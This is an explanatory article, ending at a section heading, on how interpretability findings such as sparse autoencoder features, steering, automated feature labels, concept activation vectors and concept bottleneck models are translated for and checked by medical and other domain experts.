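# Explaining Changes Inside AI Models to Domain Experts

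## What is being translated, and what an expert can check

Artificial neural networks are computer programs that turn an input, such as a patient's notes or the structure of a molecule, into an output by passing long lists of numbers through a series of layers. A training procedure automatically adjusts the network until its outputs are good enough. Afterwards, even the developers cannot tell by looking at the numbers why one patient received a high risk score and another did not. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to find out why. Researchers can identify patterns in a network's numbers that correspond to ideas people recognise, and they can alter those patterns to see how the output changes.

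A domain expert, such as a clinician, chemist or lawyer, is often the best person to judge whether such a pattern makes sense, but has had no reason to study how networks compute. Somebody therefore has to translate the researchers' findings into the expert's professional terms, and the translation can lose information or add information that the findings didn't contain. Most studies of how well this translation works come from medicine, with fewer from chemistry and fewest from law.

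### Activations, features and interventions

At each layer the network computes a list of numbers for the input at hand. That list is the activation. In a large language model, a network that learns from text to predict the next word, it runs to thousands of numbers, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose a hospital's language model processes the note "allergic to penicillin, came out in hives", and one layer computes

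a = (2, 1, 1)

None of the three numbers stands for "allergy". Metzger, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Application of Sparse Autoencoders to Enhance Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, explain the reason to a medical readership: a network spreads an idea such as heart failure over many numbers, and each number takes part in many ideas. Researchers call this superposition. What may correspond to an idea is a direction, that is, a particular mix of the numbers, and such a direction is a feature. Let the feature for penicillin allergy be

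d = (0.6, 0.8, 0)

To find how strongly it is present, multiply the two lists entry by entry and add the results. This is the dot product:

a · d = 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 + 1 × 0 = 2

An intervention is a deliberate change to the activation. The commonest kind, steering, adds a multiple of the feature's direction. Adding three times d gives

a + 3d = (3.8, 3.4, 1)

and the strength of the allergy feature rises from 2 to 5. Subtracting twice d instead gives (0.8, −0.6, 1), where the strength is 0, so the feature is gone. The network then carries on through its remaining layers from the altered numbers, and the researcher compares the new output with the old one.

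Adding 3d can also change the strength of other features. If the same layer has a feature for "anxious patient" with the direction (0, 0.6, 0.8), its strength is 1.4 in the original activation and 2.84 after the researcher adds 3d. It about doubles, although the researcher did not intend to change it, because the two directions overlap. Some overlap is unavoidable in a network with more features than numbers in its activations. This is one source of off-target change, meaning any change in the output other than the one the researcher wanted.

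Researchers find these directions in two main ways. One is to train a probe, a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples (notes with and without an allergy, for instance) to tell the two groups apart by their activations. The weights it learns are a direction. A probe can only look for an idea that somebody already had in mind. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, starts without a list of ideas. It is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features, drawn from a large set that it learns along the way. Metzger and colleagues give the quantity that training makes as small as possible, in its classical form:

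L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁

Here x is the activation, x̂ is the SAE's rebuilt copy and c is the list of feature strengths. The first term grows when the copy is poor. The second is the sum of the sizes of the strengths, so it grows when the SAE uses many features at once, and α sets how much weight sparseness gets relative to accuracy. Any part of x that x̂ fails to reproduce is missing from every explanation that researchers later build on the features. The SAE identifies features only by number, so someone has to name them from the examples that activate them.

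Each SAE covers one layer. Metzger and colleagues estimate that training one costs roughly $1,000 to $4,000 in rented computing, and they warn against treating the result as a full account of a model's reasoning.

### Four questions for the expert

Now imagine that researchers bring the allergy feature to a physician. There are four quite different things they might want to know:

- What does the feature respond to?
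- Does the model use it?
- What does changing it do to the output?
- Is the result good medicine? (For other professions, is it good chemistry, or good law?)

A physician can do a lot to work out what the feature responds to. She can read the notes in which it is strongest and check whether they all record a penicillin allergy, record drug reactions of any sort, or only contain the word "penicillin". Physicians will not always agree. Metzger and colleagues imagine a feature that activates on "chest pain", "ST segment" (part of a heart tracing) and "troponin" (a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle), which one doctor might label "myocardial infarction" and another "unstable angina". The two conditions differ in whether troponin is raised, so a doctor would know which other notes to test.

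A doctor cannot tell from medical knowledge whether the model uses the feature. A probe would find the feature's direction even if the information played no part in the model's answer. Testing whether the model uses it means removing the feature and seeing whether the prescription changes. If the prescription does not change, the result is still ambiguous, because the model may encode the same information in another direction or recover it from the text at a later layer.

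Researchers also have to test how a change affects the output, and they need an expert to interpret the results. Strengthening the allergy feature might move the model from amoxicillin to azithromycin, as hoped, but it might also halve the dose, which a researcher with no medical training could easily miss. Even a striking effect does not prove that the model relies on the feature in ordinary use, because strong steering can push an activation far beyond anything a real note would produce.

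The last question is the only one that experts can answer entirely from their professional knowledge. Azithromycin is a reasonable choice for many patients with a penicillin allergy but a poor one for some patients with a heart rhythm disorder, so a model could use its allergy feature exactly as intended and still give bad advice. Metzger and colleagues make the same distinction when they describe SAEs as tools for auditing a model after the fact. If features for "interstitial edema" and "cardiomegaly on chest x-ray" are active when a model diagnoses acute heart failure, they give the diagnosis some context but do not establish that it is correct or safe.

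The same division holds outside medicine. A chemist can see that the molecules that most activate a feature all have a nitro group on an aromatic ring, and she knows that many such compounds damage DNA. But she can't tell from this whether a model's toxicity score depends on the nitro group or on something that accompanies it in the training data. A lawyer can confirm that a feature responds to limitation periods and that the resulting advice is right in his jurisdiction, but he needs a test to tell whether the advice came from that feature.

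Writers on medical AI sometimes treat these questions as one. *Putting the I in AML*, a 2026 overview of AI in acute myeloid leukemia, considers a model that relies heavily on CD33, a protein on the surface of blood cells. The model might be picking up real biology or a staining artifact, and the overview says only a hematologist who knows the disease can tell which. That seems half right. It takes a hematologist to suspect the stain, but to find out whether the model depends on it, one would have to stain the same samples differently and run the model again.

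### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it accurately describes what the model computes, and plausible if a reader finds it convincing. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) urged researchers to distinguish between such criteria when evaluating explanations and to state which one they are measuring.

Suppose a model that flags pneumonia on chest X-rays has learned to respond to a small marker in the corner of the film, which shows that the image came from a portable scanner. The marker predicts pneumonia fairly well because very sick patients get portable scans. If an explanation attributed a positive result to a cloudy patch in the lower right lung, a radiologist would find it convincing, but it would be false, because covering the patch barely changes the score. An explanation that pointed to the marker would be true,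 because covering the marker makes the score drop sharply, and it would expose the model's fault. Yet a radiologist might well dismiss it as a glitch in the explanation software, because no competent colleague would diagnose pneumonia from a label.

Real cases are seldom so clear-cut. If the marker accounts for most of the score and the patch for the rest, the explanation that names the patch is partly faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argued for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree for much the same reason. They thought an all-or-nothing standard may be unrealistic.

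Expert approval is evidence that an explanation is plausible, but it is easy to mistake for evidence that the explanation is correct. *Putting the I in AML* praises SCEMILA, a system that marks the blood cells it weighted most heavily, because 89% of those cells matched expert-labelled features. This agreement is encouraging, but it cannot by itself show that the marked cells produced the diagnosis. Clinicians also seem to like explanations that agree with them. In the interviews behind *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, published in May 2026, a senior doctor preferred one explanation method because "it fits with my ground truth", and seven participants wanted explanations to match the clinician's own mental model. Four spoke of plausible explanations that could either reinforce or challenge their view.

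The literature uses the term "faithfulness" inconsistently. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) warns that fluent explanations need not be faithful to the computation behind an answer, which is the sense used here. It then describes faithfulness as a question of whether the cited clinical facts "actually support the model's current answer". These senses differ, because a fact can support an answer medically without having played any part in producing it. *Explainable AI in medicine* (2025) points out that an explanation has to be both accurate about how the output arose and easy to grasp in a busy clinic, and that these aims are in tension. Simplifying an explanation to help the clinician can make it less faithful.

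### What experts ask for

For *Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Mingels, Piehl and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight Dutch clinicians and eight AI experts about software that predicts how a patient will fare or recommends a treatment. The clinicians wanted above all to compare their patient with those in the training data, which meant knowing where those patients came from, how many there were, and whom the developers had left out. They also found it hard to act on the standard performance figure, the area under the curve (AUC), which measures how well a model ranks patients with a condition above those without it. One clinician observed that a model with an AUC of 0.88 may still strike the wrong balance between missed cases and false alarms for the decision at hand. Both groups wanted specific warnings about misuse, but AI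 experts were inclined to block predictions outside a system's scope, while some clinicians insisted that the judgement was theirs.

Nothing on that list concerns features or activations. The absence is weak evidence, because no participant saw an explanation of an internal feature. The interviewers showed them three templates for documenting a model, filled in for a fairly transparent kind of model. The sample was also small and self-selected, since 18 of the 26 clinicians invited declined.

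*Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (Mingels, Piehl and colleagues, 2026) draws on the same sixteen interviews, so the two papers make up one body of evidence. It concludes that clinicians care more about how to interpret an output and act on it than about a model's inner workings. It also describes clinicians running their own experiments. For an 80-year-old who seemed unusually vigorous, one would enter an age of 70 to see how the prediction changed. This tests how changing an input affects the output, without requiring access to the model's internals. The weakness is in interpreting the result, because the new prediction is for a 70-year-old, and a fit 80-year-old may not respond to treatment like one.

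Other work also suggests that experts care about a model's general character. According to *Clinicians' Voice* (2024), an earlier study by Cai and colleagues found that pathologists wanted to know how conservative or liberal a tool's decisions were, and what data it had learned from. By contrast, *Improving Explainability and Integrability of Medical AI*, a 2025 review, found that 14 of 16 relevant articles stressed explanations of the output, while only three reported an interest in the data and their preparation. These differences may come more from the interviewers' materials than from the professions, since people who have just looked at a documentation template will talk about documentation.

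Studies that put actual explanations on the screen find that clinicians like them. Of the 33 physicians whom Wagner and Schlippe (2026), in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, surveyed, 88% agreed that it matters that AI explains a diagnosis, and they rated a box around the suspicious region together with a written report above the alternatives. Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026), in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, went further and generated explanations from a working model, trained on 284,302 hospital admissions, that predicts death or transfer to intensive care within 24 hours. Thirty-nine nurses and physicians each reviewed five synthetic patients. For every patient they saw

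- an attribution, which scores how much each measurement contributed;
- a counterfactual, which gives altered measurements that would bring the risk below a threshold;
- a rule, which lists conditions sufficient for the prediction.

Every kind of explanation increased participants' trust in the model and their sense of understanding it. Attributions had the largest effect, and nearly half of the participants preferred to see several kinds together. But an expert clinician had confirmed beforehand that all five patients looked high-risk, so participants never saw a prediction they should have doubted. The increase in trust therefore doesn't show whether explanations help experts catch errors. Testing that would require a different kind of trial.

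Preferences also vary with the reader's role. *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence*, a November 2026 news report, described a study that used clinical scenarios. Physicians and people standing in for patients both valued explanations in terms of causes and mechanisms, but the stand-in patients were significantly more satisfied than the physicians with counterfactual explanations. Satisfaction again measures plausibility. Within medicine, *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, a 2026 review, suggests that an endoscopist may need to see where a lesion is, whereas a pathologist may want traceable evidence in the tissue.

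### The legal duty of human oversight

Physicians also have reason to care because they answer for the outcome. In *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems*, Mansi and Riedl (2025) interviewed ten physicians about where they expected errors with medical AI. The study starts from the premise that designers of explanations have paid too little attention to physicians' legal worries.

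Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, applies to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Developers must build such a system so that the people who oversee it can understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard, override or stop it. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's advice. The Act mentions interpretation tools but does not specify what they must show. *Ethical Considerations on Artificial Intelligence, Health and Health Care* (2026) takes the more demanding view that oversight works only if clinicians can understand how a system arrives at its output. Most of the Dutch clinicians felt they lacked the expertise or resources to assess a system independently, so they relied on developers and review boards.

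As of December 2026, these requirements do not yet apply. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that came into force on 27 July postponed them, the National Law Review reported. According to Leaseurope, a leasing industry federation, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. Medical devices fall in the product group, so much clinical software has until 2028. The stand-alone list covers systems that help courts research and interpret the law, but not a private firm's research tool as such. A model that predicts toxicity for a chemistry laboratory would usually fall outside both groups.

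## Naming learned features from the examples that activate them

A trained SAE can have tens of thousands of features, more than any physician has time to name by reading notes, so researchers usually use a language model to name them. They give the model examples that activate a feature, and it writes a label such as "penicillin allergy". The researchers then check how well that label predicts which other inputs activate the feature.

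### Writing the label

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Train an SAE on activations from one layer of the model.
2. Run a large set of inputs through the model and collect, for each feature, some inputs that activate it and some that do not.
3. Show both groups to a language model, the labeller, and ask it what the activating inputs have in common.
4. Give a language model the label and a set of new inputs, and ask it which of them activate the feature.

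Nothing in the first step concerns meaning. Training minimises the quantity given earlier, ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁, where the rebuilt copy is a weighted sum of feature directions:

x̂ = c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + cₘdₘ

Here m is the number of features, usually several times the number of entries in x. For any one input, most of the strengths c are zero. Many newer SAEs drop the penalty α‖c‖₁ and instead keep only the strongest few features. Neither method guarantees that the features will be concepts, so researchers need the other three steps to check.

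*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) introduced this kind of labelling. It labelled neurons, the individual numbers in an activation, but the method works the same way for SAE features. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) recounts how the scoring developed. Bills and colleagues had a second model guess from the label how active the neuron would be on the text, then scored the label by how well the guesses correlated with the neuron's measured activity. This takes a lot of compute. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo and colleagues, 2024) replaced it with yes-or-no tasks that take less. In "detection", the second model decides whether a text activates the feature. In "fuzzing", it gets a text with some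 words marked and decides whether those words activate the feature.

### Scoring the label

Suppose the label is "penicillin allergy". Its recall is the share of activating texts that the label fits, and its precision is the share of texts fitting the label that really do activate the feature. A label that is too narrow has low recall, and one that is too broad has low precision. F1 combines the two:

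F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is 1 for a perfect label and falls towards 0 if either precision or recall does. Researchers usually test on equal numbers of activating and non-activating texts, so guessing by coin flip gives an F1 of about 0.5. But a label so vague that it fits every text has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5, which gives an F1 of 0.67. So an F1 between 0.6 and 0.7 is poor evidence that a label has captured anything about the feature.

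### The features of a radiology model

In *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025) applied the procedure to MAIRA-2, a Microsoft model that drafts the findings section of a chest X-ray report from the X-rays and text such as the reason for the examination and the previous report. The researchers ran the model on 158,555 training examples from MIMIC-CXR, a collection of de-identified X-rays and reports, and recorded activations at a middle layer. Each activation has 4,096 numbers, which the SAE rewrote in terms of 16,384 features.

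GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model, labelled the features. For each feature, it received 50 text excerpts, half with activations in the top tenth of the feature's range and half with none. GPT-4o also did the scoring, using up to 200 excerpts from other patients.

Bouzid and colleagues did not show the labeller any X-rays, because they doubted that general-purpose models of the GPT-4 family could read chest X-rays reliably. They replaced each image with a placeholder, so if a feature responds to something visible on the X-ray, the labeller can only infer this from the nearby words. They also tried adding the written findings as a substitute for the image. To their surprise, this did not produce more interpretable features, perhaps because many excerpts already contained part of the findings.

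Of the 16,384 features, 288 (1.8%) scored above 0.75, while 7,500 (46%) scored below 0.5. A radiologist could readily check the best labels, such as "Descriptions of findings related to chest tube placement or removal", which scored 0.96. Some good labels describe prose style rather than medicine. For example, one feature, which scored 0.93, responds to the word "however" when it introduces a possible problem. Seventeen features, each scoring 0.50, shared the label "Comparative analysis of current and prior imaging findings", which describes much of the content of a radiology report.

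The scores may be low because the features have no single meaning, or because they have one that a labeller without images could not find. The study can't distinguish between these explanations. Bouzid and colleagues also discovered afterwards that they had reversed a setting in the SAE's training, which seems to have made the features slightly less interpretable. The 1.8% is hard to compare with other work because most earlier studies scored only a selection of features, while this one scored nearly all of them. Steering MAIRA-2 with its best-labelled features had mixed success, as a later section describes.

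Recall was consistently higher than precision, so the labels tended to be too broad. The F1 scores understate this problem because a balanced test leaves out most of the false positives that broad labels would produce.

### Why rarity matters

Take a label with 90% recall and a 20% false-alarm rate, which means that it also fits a fifth of the texts that do not activate the feature. Here is how it performs on a balanced test and on a more realistic mix in which the feature is active in 1% of cases:

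| | Balanced test | Realistic mix |
|---|---|---|
| Texts that activate the feature | 100 | 100 |
| Texts that do not | 100 | 9,900 |
| Activating texts that the label fits | 90 | 90 |
| False alarms | 20 | 1,980 |
| Precision | 82% | 4% |
| F1 | 0.86 | 0.08 |

The label and the feature are the same in both columns. Only the proportion of activating texts has changed.

When a feature is active on a patient's note, its label fits nine times out of ten, so a physician can use the label as a rough description of what the model has picked up. However, she cannot conclude from an inactive feature that the model has missed what the label describes. The feature is inactive on most notes that fit its label, presumably because it responds to something narrower. For example, a feature labelled "penicillin allergy" might respond only to allergies that cause hives, so it could be inactive on a note about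 anaphylaxis even if the model has picked up the allergy.

Features in real models can be much rarer than 1%. One of MAIRA-2's best labels, with an F1 of 0.97, is "Elevation of the hemidiaphragm", meaning that one half of the diaphragm sits too high. Bouzid and colleagues found that the feature was active in only 159 of 500,000 samples. A label with 97% recall and 3% false alarms would score 0.97 on a balanced test. Across all 500,000 samples, though, it would fit about 154 that activate the feature and 15,000 that do not, which is a precision of 1%. The true false-alarm rate may be far lower than 3%, but a test with about a hundred non-activating texts is too small to show it. (A second feature had the same label, so an inactive feature might also mean that its twin was active instead.)

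The recall figure is also limited to strong activations, because the MAIRA-2 study scored labels on activations from the top fifth of each feature's range. Weak activations may mean something else, and nobody tested whether the labels fit them.

### Labels written from images

Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, gave their labeller the images themselves. They trained SAEs on 909,873 CT and MRI slices, using activations from two image models: BiomedParse, which was trained on biomedical images, and DINOv3, a general-purpose model. For each model, they picked the 100 features whose most strongly activating images agreed best on which organs were present. MedGemma, Google's medical language model, then labelled each feature from five images and accompanying data, including scan type, anatomy and patient demographics.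 A separate run of MedGemma tried to identify the true label among five candidates. It ranked the true label first for 83 of the 100 DINOv3 features and 70 of the 100 BiomedParse features. Random guessing would be right for about 20 of each 100.

This is an easier test than detection. The judge saw the same five images as the labeller, so the result doesn't show that a label predicts activation on new scans. The four wrong labels came at random from other features, so a judge can reject "brain MRI" for a set of abdominal CTs even if the right label is imprecise. The scans also show normal anatomy, so the test leaves out most of what a radiologist looks for. Wesp and colleagues describe evaluation by experts as a key next step.

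### What medical experts could predict

Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), in *Explanations that Transfer*, consulted experts. They work at Doctolib, a French health technology company, and studied a system that finds medical passages to answer a user's question. Their sparse autoencoder (SAE) has 3,072 features, of which at most 64 are active for any one text. The system ranks passages by comparing their features with those of the question, so the features directly determine the ranking. This is unusual, since most models work without an SAE.

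A small version of MedGemma labelled each feature using the five passages and five questions that activated it most, plus two passages that did not activate it. Its instructions required plain language and no abbreviations, for example "heart attack" instead of "MI". This wording suits patients but may blur distinctions that matter to a cardiologist.

Five medical experts then read the labels of 30 features, each paired with a passage, and rated how likely the passage was to activate the feature, from 1 ("definitely not") to 4 ("definitely yes"). Half of the passages did activate their feature. The correlation between the experts' average ratings and whether the passages activated their features was r = 0.81, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The AUC was 0.92, so a randomly chosen activating passage would get a higher rating than a randomly chosen non-activating one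 about 92% of the time. The average ratings correctly classified 27 of the 30 passages, and the three errors were all activating passages classified as non-activating.

This is the best evidence so far that experts can use automatic labels to predict what a feature responds to, but it covers only good labels. Bouchacourt and Brison drew the 30 they used at random from the 60 that scored best in an automated test of 2,379 features, about the top 2.5%. Across all the scored features, a language model that predicted activation from the labels reached an average correlation of only 0.44. The experts' correlation is not strictly comparable, because it pools thirty passages instead of averaging over features, but the gap gives some idea of how much the selection matters. The sample is also small. With 15 non-activating passages, zero false alarms is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of nearly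 20%, the rate that made precision so low in the example above. The experts were clinicians who work with Doctolib, and Bouchacourt and Brison call for a larger study.

One example shows how a physician might use such labels. A test question asked what laboratory monitoring newborns on oral retinoids need, and how often. The system ranked a passage about acne patients fourth and the passage with the answer twenty-third. A pediatrician could see why from the labels. The acne passage was strong on "laboratory", "retinoids" and "surveillance", and only one of the four most decisive features, "infant health", favoured the right passage.

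In a second example, a question about kidney stones and quality of life activated a feature badly labelled "pandemic impact", although the question doesn't mention a pandemic. The feature may respond to the effects of any illness on people's lives, and the labeller perhaps happened to see examples about COVID-19. A physician who trusted the label would conclude that the system had misread the question, but the feature helped the correct passage rank first.

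### Whether another training run gives the same features

A more basic worry is that the features themselves can depend on the training run. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that SAEs can learn substantially different features even when only the random numbers used to start training differ. One run might produce a feature for penicillin allergy, while another might produce separate features for "drug reactions" and "antibiotics". Both sets of labels could be accurate, but a physician who had spent a month checking the first set would have to start again if the SAE were retrained. She also could not claim that the model itself uses penicillin allergy as a concept.

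In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) give evidence that an SAE can reproduce activations well without learning the right features. They built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some common and some very rare, and trained four SAE designs on them. All four reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features and the best recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. When every feature was equally common, the best design found 99.9% of them. But real concepts are not equally common, and in medicine the rare ones are often those doctors most need help with.

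A partial reply comes from pathology. In *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading*, Zafeiriou, Kallipolitis and Maglogiannis (2026) trained an SAE on prostate biopsies and tied some of its features to tissue patterns that pathologists had outlined by hand. This gave names to 69 of the 2,048 features, grouped under six patterns. They did the naming seven times, three of them with SAEs trained independently from scratch. The AUROC for locating the right tissue with the named features varied by less than 0.01 for five of the six patterns, but ranged from 0.72 to 0.86 for comedonecrosis (dead tissue inside tumour glands).

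So an expert's concept can survive a change of SAE even if the individual features do not. But these names came from the pathologists' outlines, and training adjusted the SAE to match them. Automatic labelling does not use such outlines, and the prostate study does not show that automatic labels would be equally stable. The next section covers methods that start from the experts' own vocabulary.

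### Good labels for networks that have learned nothing

Heap and colleagues tested models that had never learned anything. They took Pythia, a family of open language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion adjustable numbers, and replaced those numbers with random ones. They then trained SAEs on the activations, had a language model label 100 features from each SAE, and scored the labels by fuzzing. The scores for the random and trained networks overlapped in the largest model and were further apart in the small ones. As a control, the researchers also fed the trained network fresh noise in place of each word, and the scores dropped almost to chance.

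The likely reason is that a random network scrambles words consistently. "Penicillin" produces much the same pattern wherever it occurs, so an SAE can find a feature for the word, and a labeller can describe that feature accurately. Heap and colleagues found that features of the random networks tended to respond to one word or a handful, at every depth. In the trained network, features from later layers responded to a wider variety of words, as one would expect if they stood for something more abstract.

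This weakens label scores as evidence of learning, but it doesn't show that the labels are false. A label saying that a feature responds to the word "penicillin" can still be correct. Heap and colleagues claim only that average label scores fail to reveal whether SAEs find anything extra in trained models. Researchers should therefore test labels on examples that separate the concept from the word, which experts are well placed to supply. A physician, for example, can easily write a note that describes a penicillin allergy without using either word.

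Korznikov and colleagues ran a related test on a properly trained model, using SAEs that were partly random. When feature directions had to stay close to their random starting points, the labels scored 0.88 on average, against 0.90 for a fully trained SAE. This small gap is weaker evidence against SAEs than it may seem, because each direction could still turn by about 37 degrees, which leaves plenty of room for learning. When they instead fixed at random which inputs would activate each feature, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7. They present their results as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict on SAEs.

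Few medical studies include such a control. Wesp and colleagues trained SAEs on a version of BiomedParse with random weights, and the features were generally less coherent than those from the real BiomedParse, although the ranges of scores overlapped (0.04–0.20 versus 0.04–0.39). But they left the random network out of the labelling test, on the grounds that it had no meaningful structure, so the study doesn't show how many of the random network's features would have passed.

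### Training the SAE on one field's text

If SAEs mostly learn what is common in their training data, one remedy is to make the expert's concepts common in that data. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025), from the London company Parsed, takes this approach by training SAEs only on medical text. The SAEs learned from the activations of Google's Gemma 2 models on about 195,000 questions and answers, most of them from medical entrance exams. On medical text, these SAEs reproduced some 15–20% more of the variation in the activations than Gemma Scope, a public set of SAEs that Google trained on general text.

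The medical SAE's listed labels also look more specific than Gemma Scope's. They include "Infectious Mononucleosis" (F1 1.00), "Taste Sensations" (0.94) and "Hair Cells in Auditory System" (0.91). The Gemma Scope examples include "The term 'often'" (0.98), the articles "a" and "an" (0.94) and variations of the word "get" (0.99), although there is also one for medical imaging (0.91). A clinician would have far more to say about the medical SAE's features, but the F1 scores do not favour them because F1 measures how predictable a feature is, and a feature for the word "often" is very predictable.

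It is plausible but not settled that training on one field gives more specific labels. The printed features are a selection, and the label scores compare a medical SAE with about 65,000 features to a general one with about 32,000, so size may account for part of the difference. Medical training also does not remove features that respond to spelling. The medical SAE has a feature labeled "Lapse Feature" (0.97) whose examples are a prolapsed heart valve and a prolapsed uterus, which share a word but are clinically unrelated.

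Specialised labels may also be less accurate on text from other sources. Bouchacourt and Brison wrote labels from one collection of clinical literature and reused them unchanged on five others. The average correlation between predicted and actual activation fell from 0.44 to between 0.23 and 0.33. A hospital that adopted labels developed on exam questions should expect some loss of accuracy on its own notes.

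The evidence favours specialising the SAE, but not the model under study. In the study by Wesp and colleagues, the general-purpose DINOv3 gave more coherent features and better labels than the biomedical model BiomedParse.

There is very little evidence from outside medicine. O'Neill and colleagues mention SAEs that found features for binding sites in proteins and for the boundaries between coding and non-coding stretches of DNA, but these belong to biology, which is only closely related to chemistry. Korznikov and colleagues note that early SAE work on small language models found features for legal terminology. None of the studies described here had chemists, lawyers or financial analysts predict activations from labels, as the five medical experts did. A lawyer might well find that a feature labelled "limitation periods" responds to any deadline in a contract, but no results yet show how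 often this kind of mislabelling happens.

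## Describing representations with a fixed list of expert terms

Researchers can also start with a list of terms a profession already uses, called a concept bank, and look for where a model represents each one. A pathologist, for example, already knows what "signet ring cell" means. But the explanation can only use terms in the bank, and a method that always returns some terms will do so even when none of them fits.

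### Finding the direction for a term

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, called the direction for such a term a concept activation vector. To get the vector for "striped", they collected pictures of striped things and random pictures, then trained a probe on one layer to tell the two sets apart. The vector is the direction the probe learned. For some concepts, 30 pictures from a search engine were enough.

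Since a probe cannot reveal whether the model uses the concept, Kim and colleagues also measured how the score h for an outcome changes when the activation a moves very slightly along the vector v:

S = ∇h(a) · v

Here ∇h(a) lists how fast the score rises with each number in the activation. In the allergy example, v is (0.6, 0.8, 0). If the score for azithromycin rises at rates of (1, 0.5, −2), then S = 0.6 + 0.4 + 0 = 1, so a little more "penicillin allergy" favours azithromycin. To describe a whole class of inputs, they count how often S is positive:

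TCAV score = (inputs in the class with S > 0) / (all inputs in the class)

TCAV stands for "testing with concept activation vectors". A TCAV score of 0.9 for stripes and zebras means that a nudge towards "striped" raises the zebra score on 90% of zebra pictures. It doesn't measure how much the zebra score rises, which could be a lot or hardly at all.

Even a random set of pictures gives a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the training, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and keep a concept only if its scores differ consistently from 0.5. This removes meaningless vectors, but a vector that passes can still contain more than its name suggests. When they used a vector for "CEO" to sort pictures of stripes, the top three all showed pinstripes, presumably because chief executives wear suits.

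The same thing could easily happen in medicine. If most of the example X-rays for "pneumonia" came from portable scanners, the vector would partly represent the scanner. An expert can reduce this risk by choosing contrasting examples that are closely related to the concept. For an allergy to one drug, these could be notes about other drug allergies instead of random notes. Kim and colleagues compared related concepts in this way, including the signs of diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease.

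### Building the terms into the model

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh and colleagues, 2020) proposed something more drastic, which is to make every prediction pass through the expert's terms. One network, g, turns the input x into a list of concept scores, and a second, f, makes the prediction from those scores alone:

ĉ = g(x), ŷ = f(ĉ)

Suppose f grades arthritis in a knee as 2 × "bone spurs" + 1.5 × "narrowed joint". On one X-ray, g gives scores of 0.1 and 0.8, so the grade is 0.2 + 1.2 = 1.4. A radiologist who clearly sees bone spurs can intervene in the model without knowing anything about its activations, by changing the bone spur score from 0.1 to 1, which raises the grade to 3.2.

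Her correction works as intended only if the score represents the named concept and nothing else. Scores are usually decimals, and training encourages any use of the decimals that improves the prediction. Imagine a model for chest X-rays in which g gives "consolidation" a score of 0.81 on portable scans and 0.74 on others. A radiologist would read both scores as meaning that consolidation is present, but f can learn that 0.81 indicates a portable scanner and hence a very sick patient. If she corrects the score to 1, she also erases the information about the scanner, and the prediction may change for a reason she cannot see. Researchers call this leakage. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei et al., 2021) showed that concept scores can carry information beyond the named concepts, and that the natural remedies do not fully remove it.

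Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2026), in *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation*, let an expert fix the links between concepts and diagnoses as well as the concepts themselves. Their bank has 11 findings, such as "mass" and "enlarged heart", and the model predicts six outcomes, such as pneumonia. One radiologist rated each pair of finding and outcome as strongly, weakly or not associated. The model then treats diseases as causes of findings. Given the diseases that a patient has, the probability of finding k is

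P(finding k) = 1 − (1 − λₖ) × ∏ⱼ (1 − ηⱼₖ)

where the product runs over those diseases, ηⱼₖ is the strength of the link from disease j to the finding, and λₖ is the chance that the finding appears without any of them. If λ is 0.05, and pneumonia and heart failure produce opacities with strengths of 0.3 and 0.2, a patient with both has opacities with probability 1 − 0.95 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.47. To make a diagnosis, the software goes through every combination of diseases and uses Bayes' rule to calculate how probable each one is, given the findings.

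On chest X-rays from the MIMIC-CXR collection, this model reached an AUC of 0.80, against 0.76 for a version that learned the links from data and 0.68 for a network that predicted diseases directly from the image. The radiologist's table helped, perhaps by preventing links that no radiologist would accept. Without it, training linked a collapsed lung to the finding "unremarkable" with a strength of 0.46.

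It is less clear that the explanations are faithful. Rafferty and colleagues report under the heading "graph faithfulness" that the links in their model agree with the radiologist's table, but they built the table into the model, so links that the radiologist ruled out do not exist and have a strength of zero. Agreement with an expert is also a sign of plausibility rather than faithfulness. Leakage remains possible because the first network passes on decimal probabilities. Rafferty and colleagues leave formal evaluation by radiologists to future work.

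### SCOPE and its 989 pathology terms

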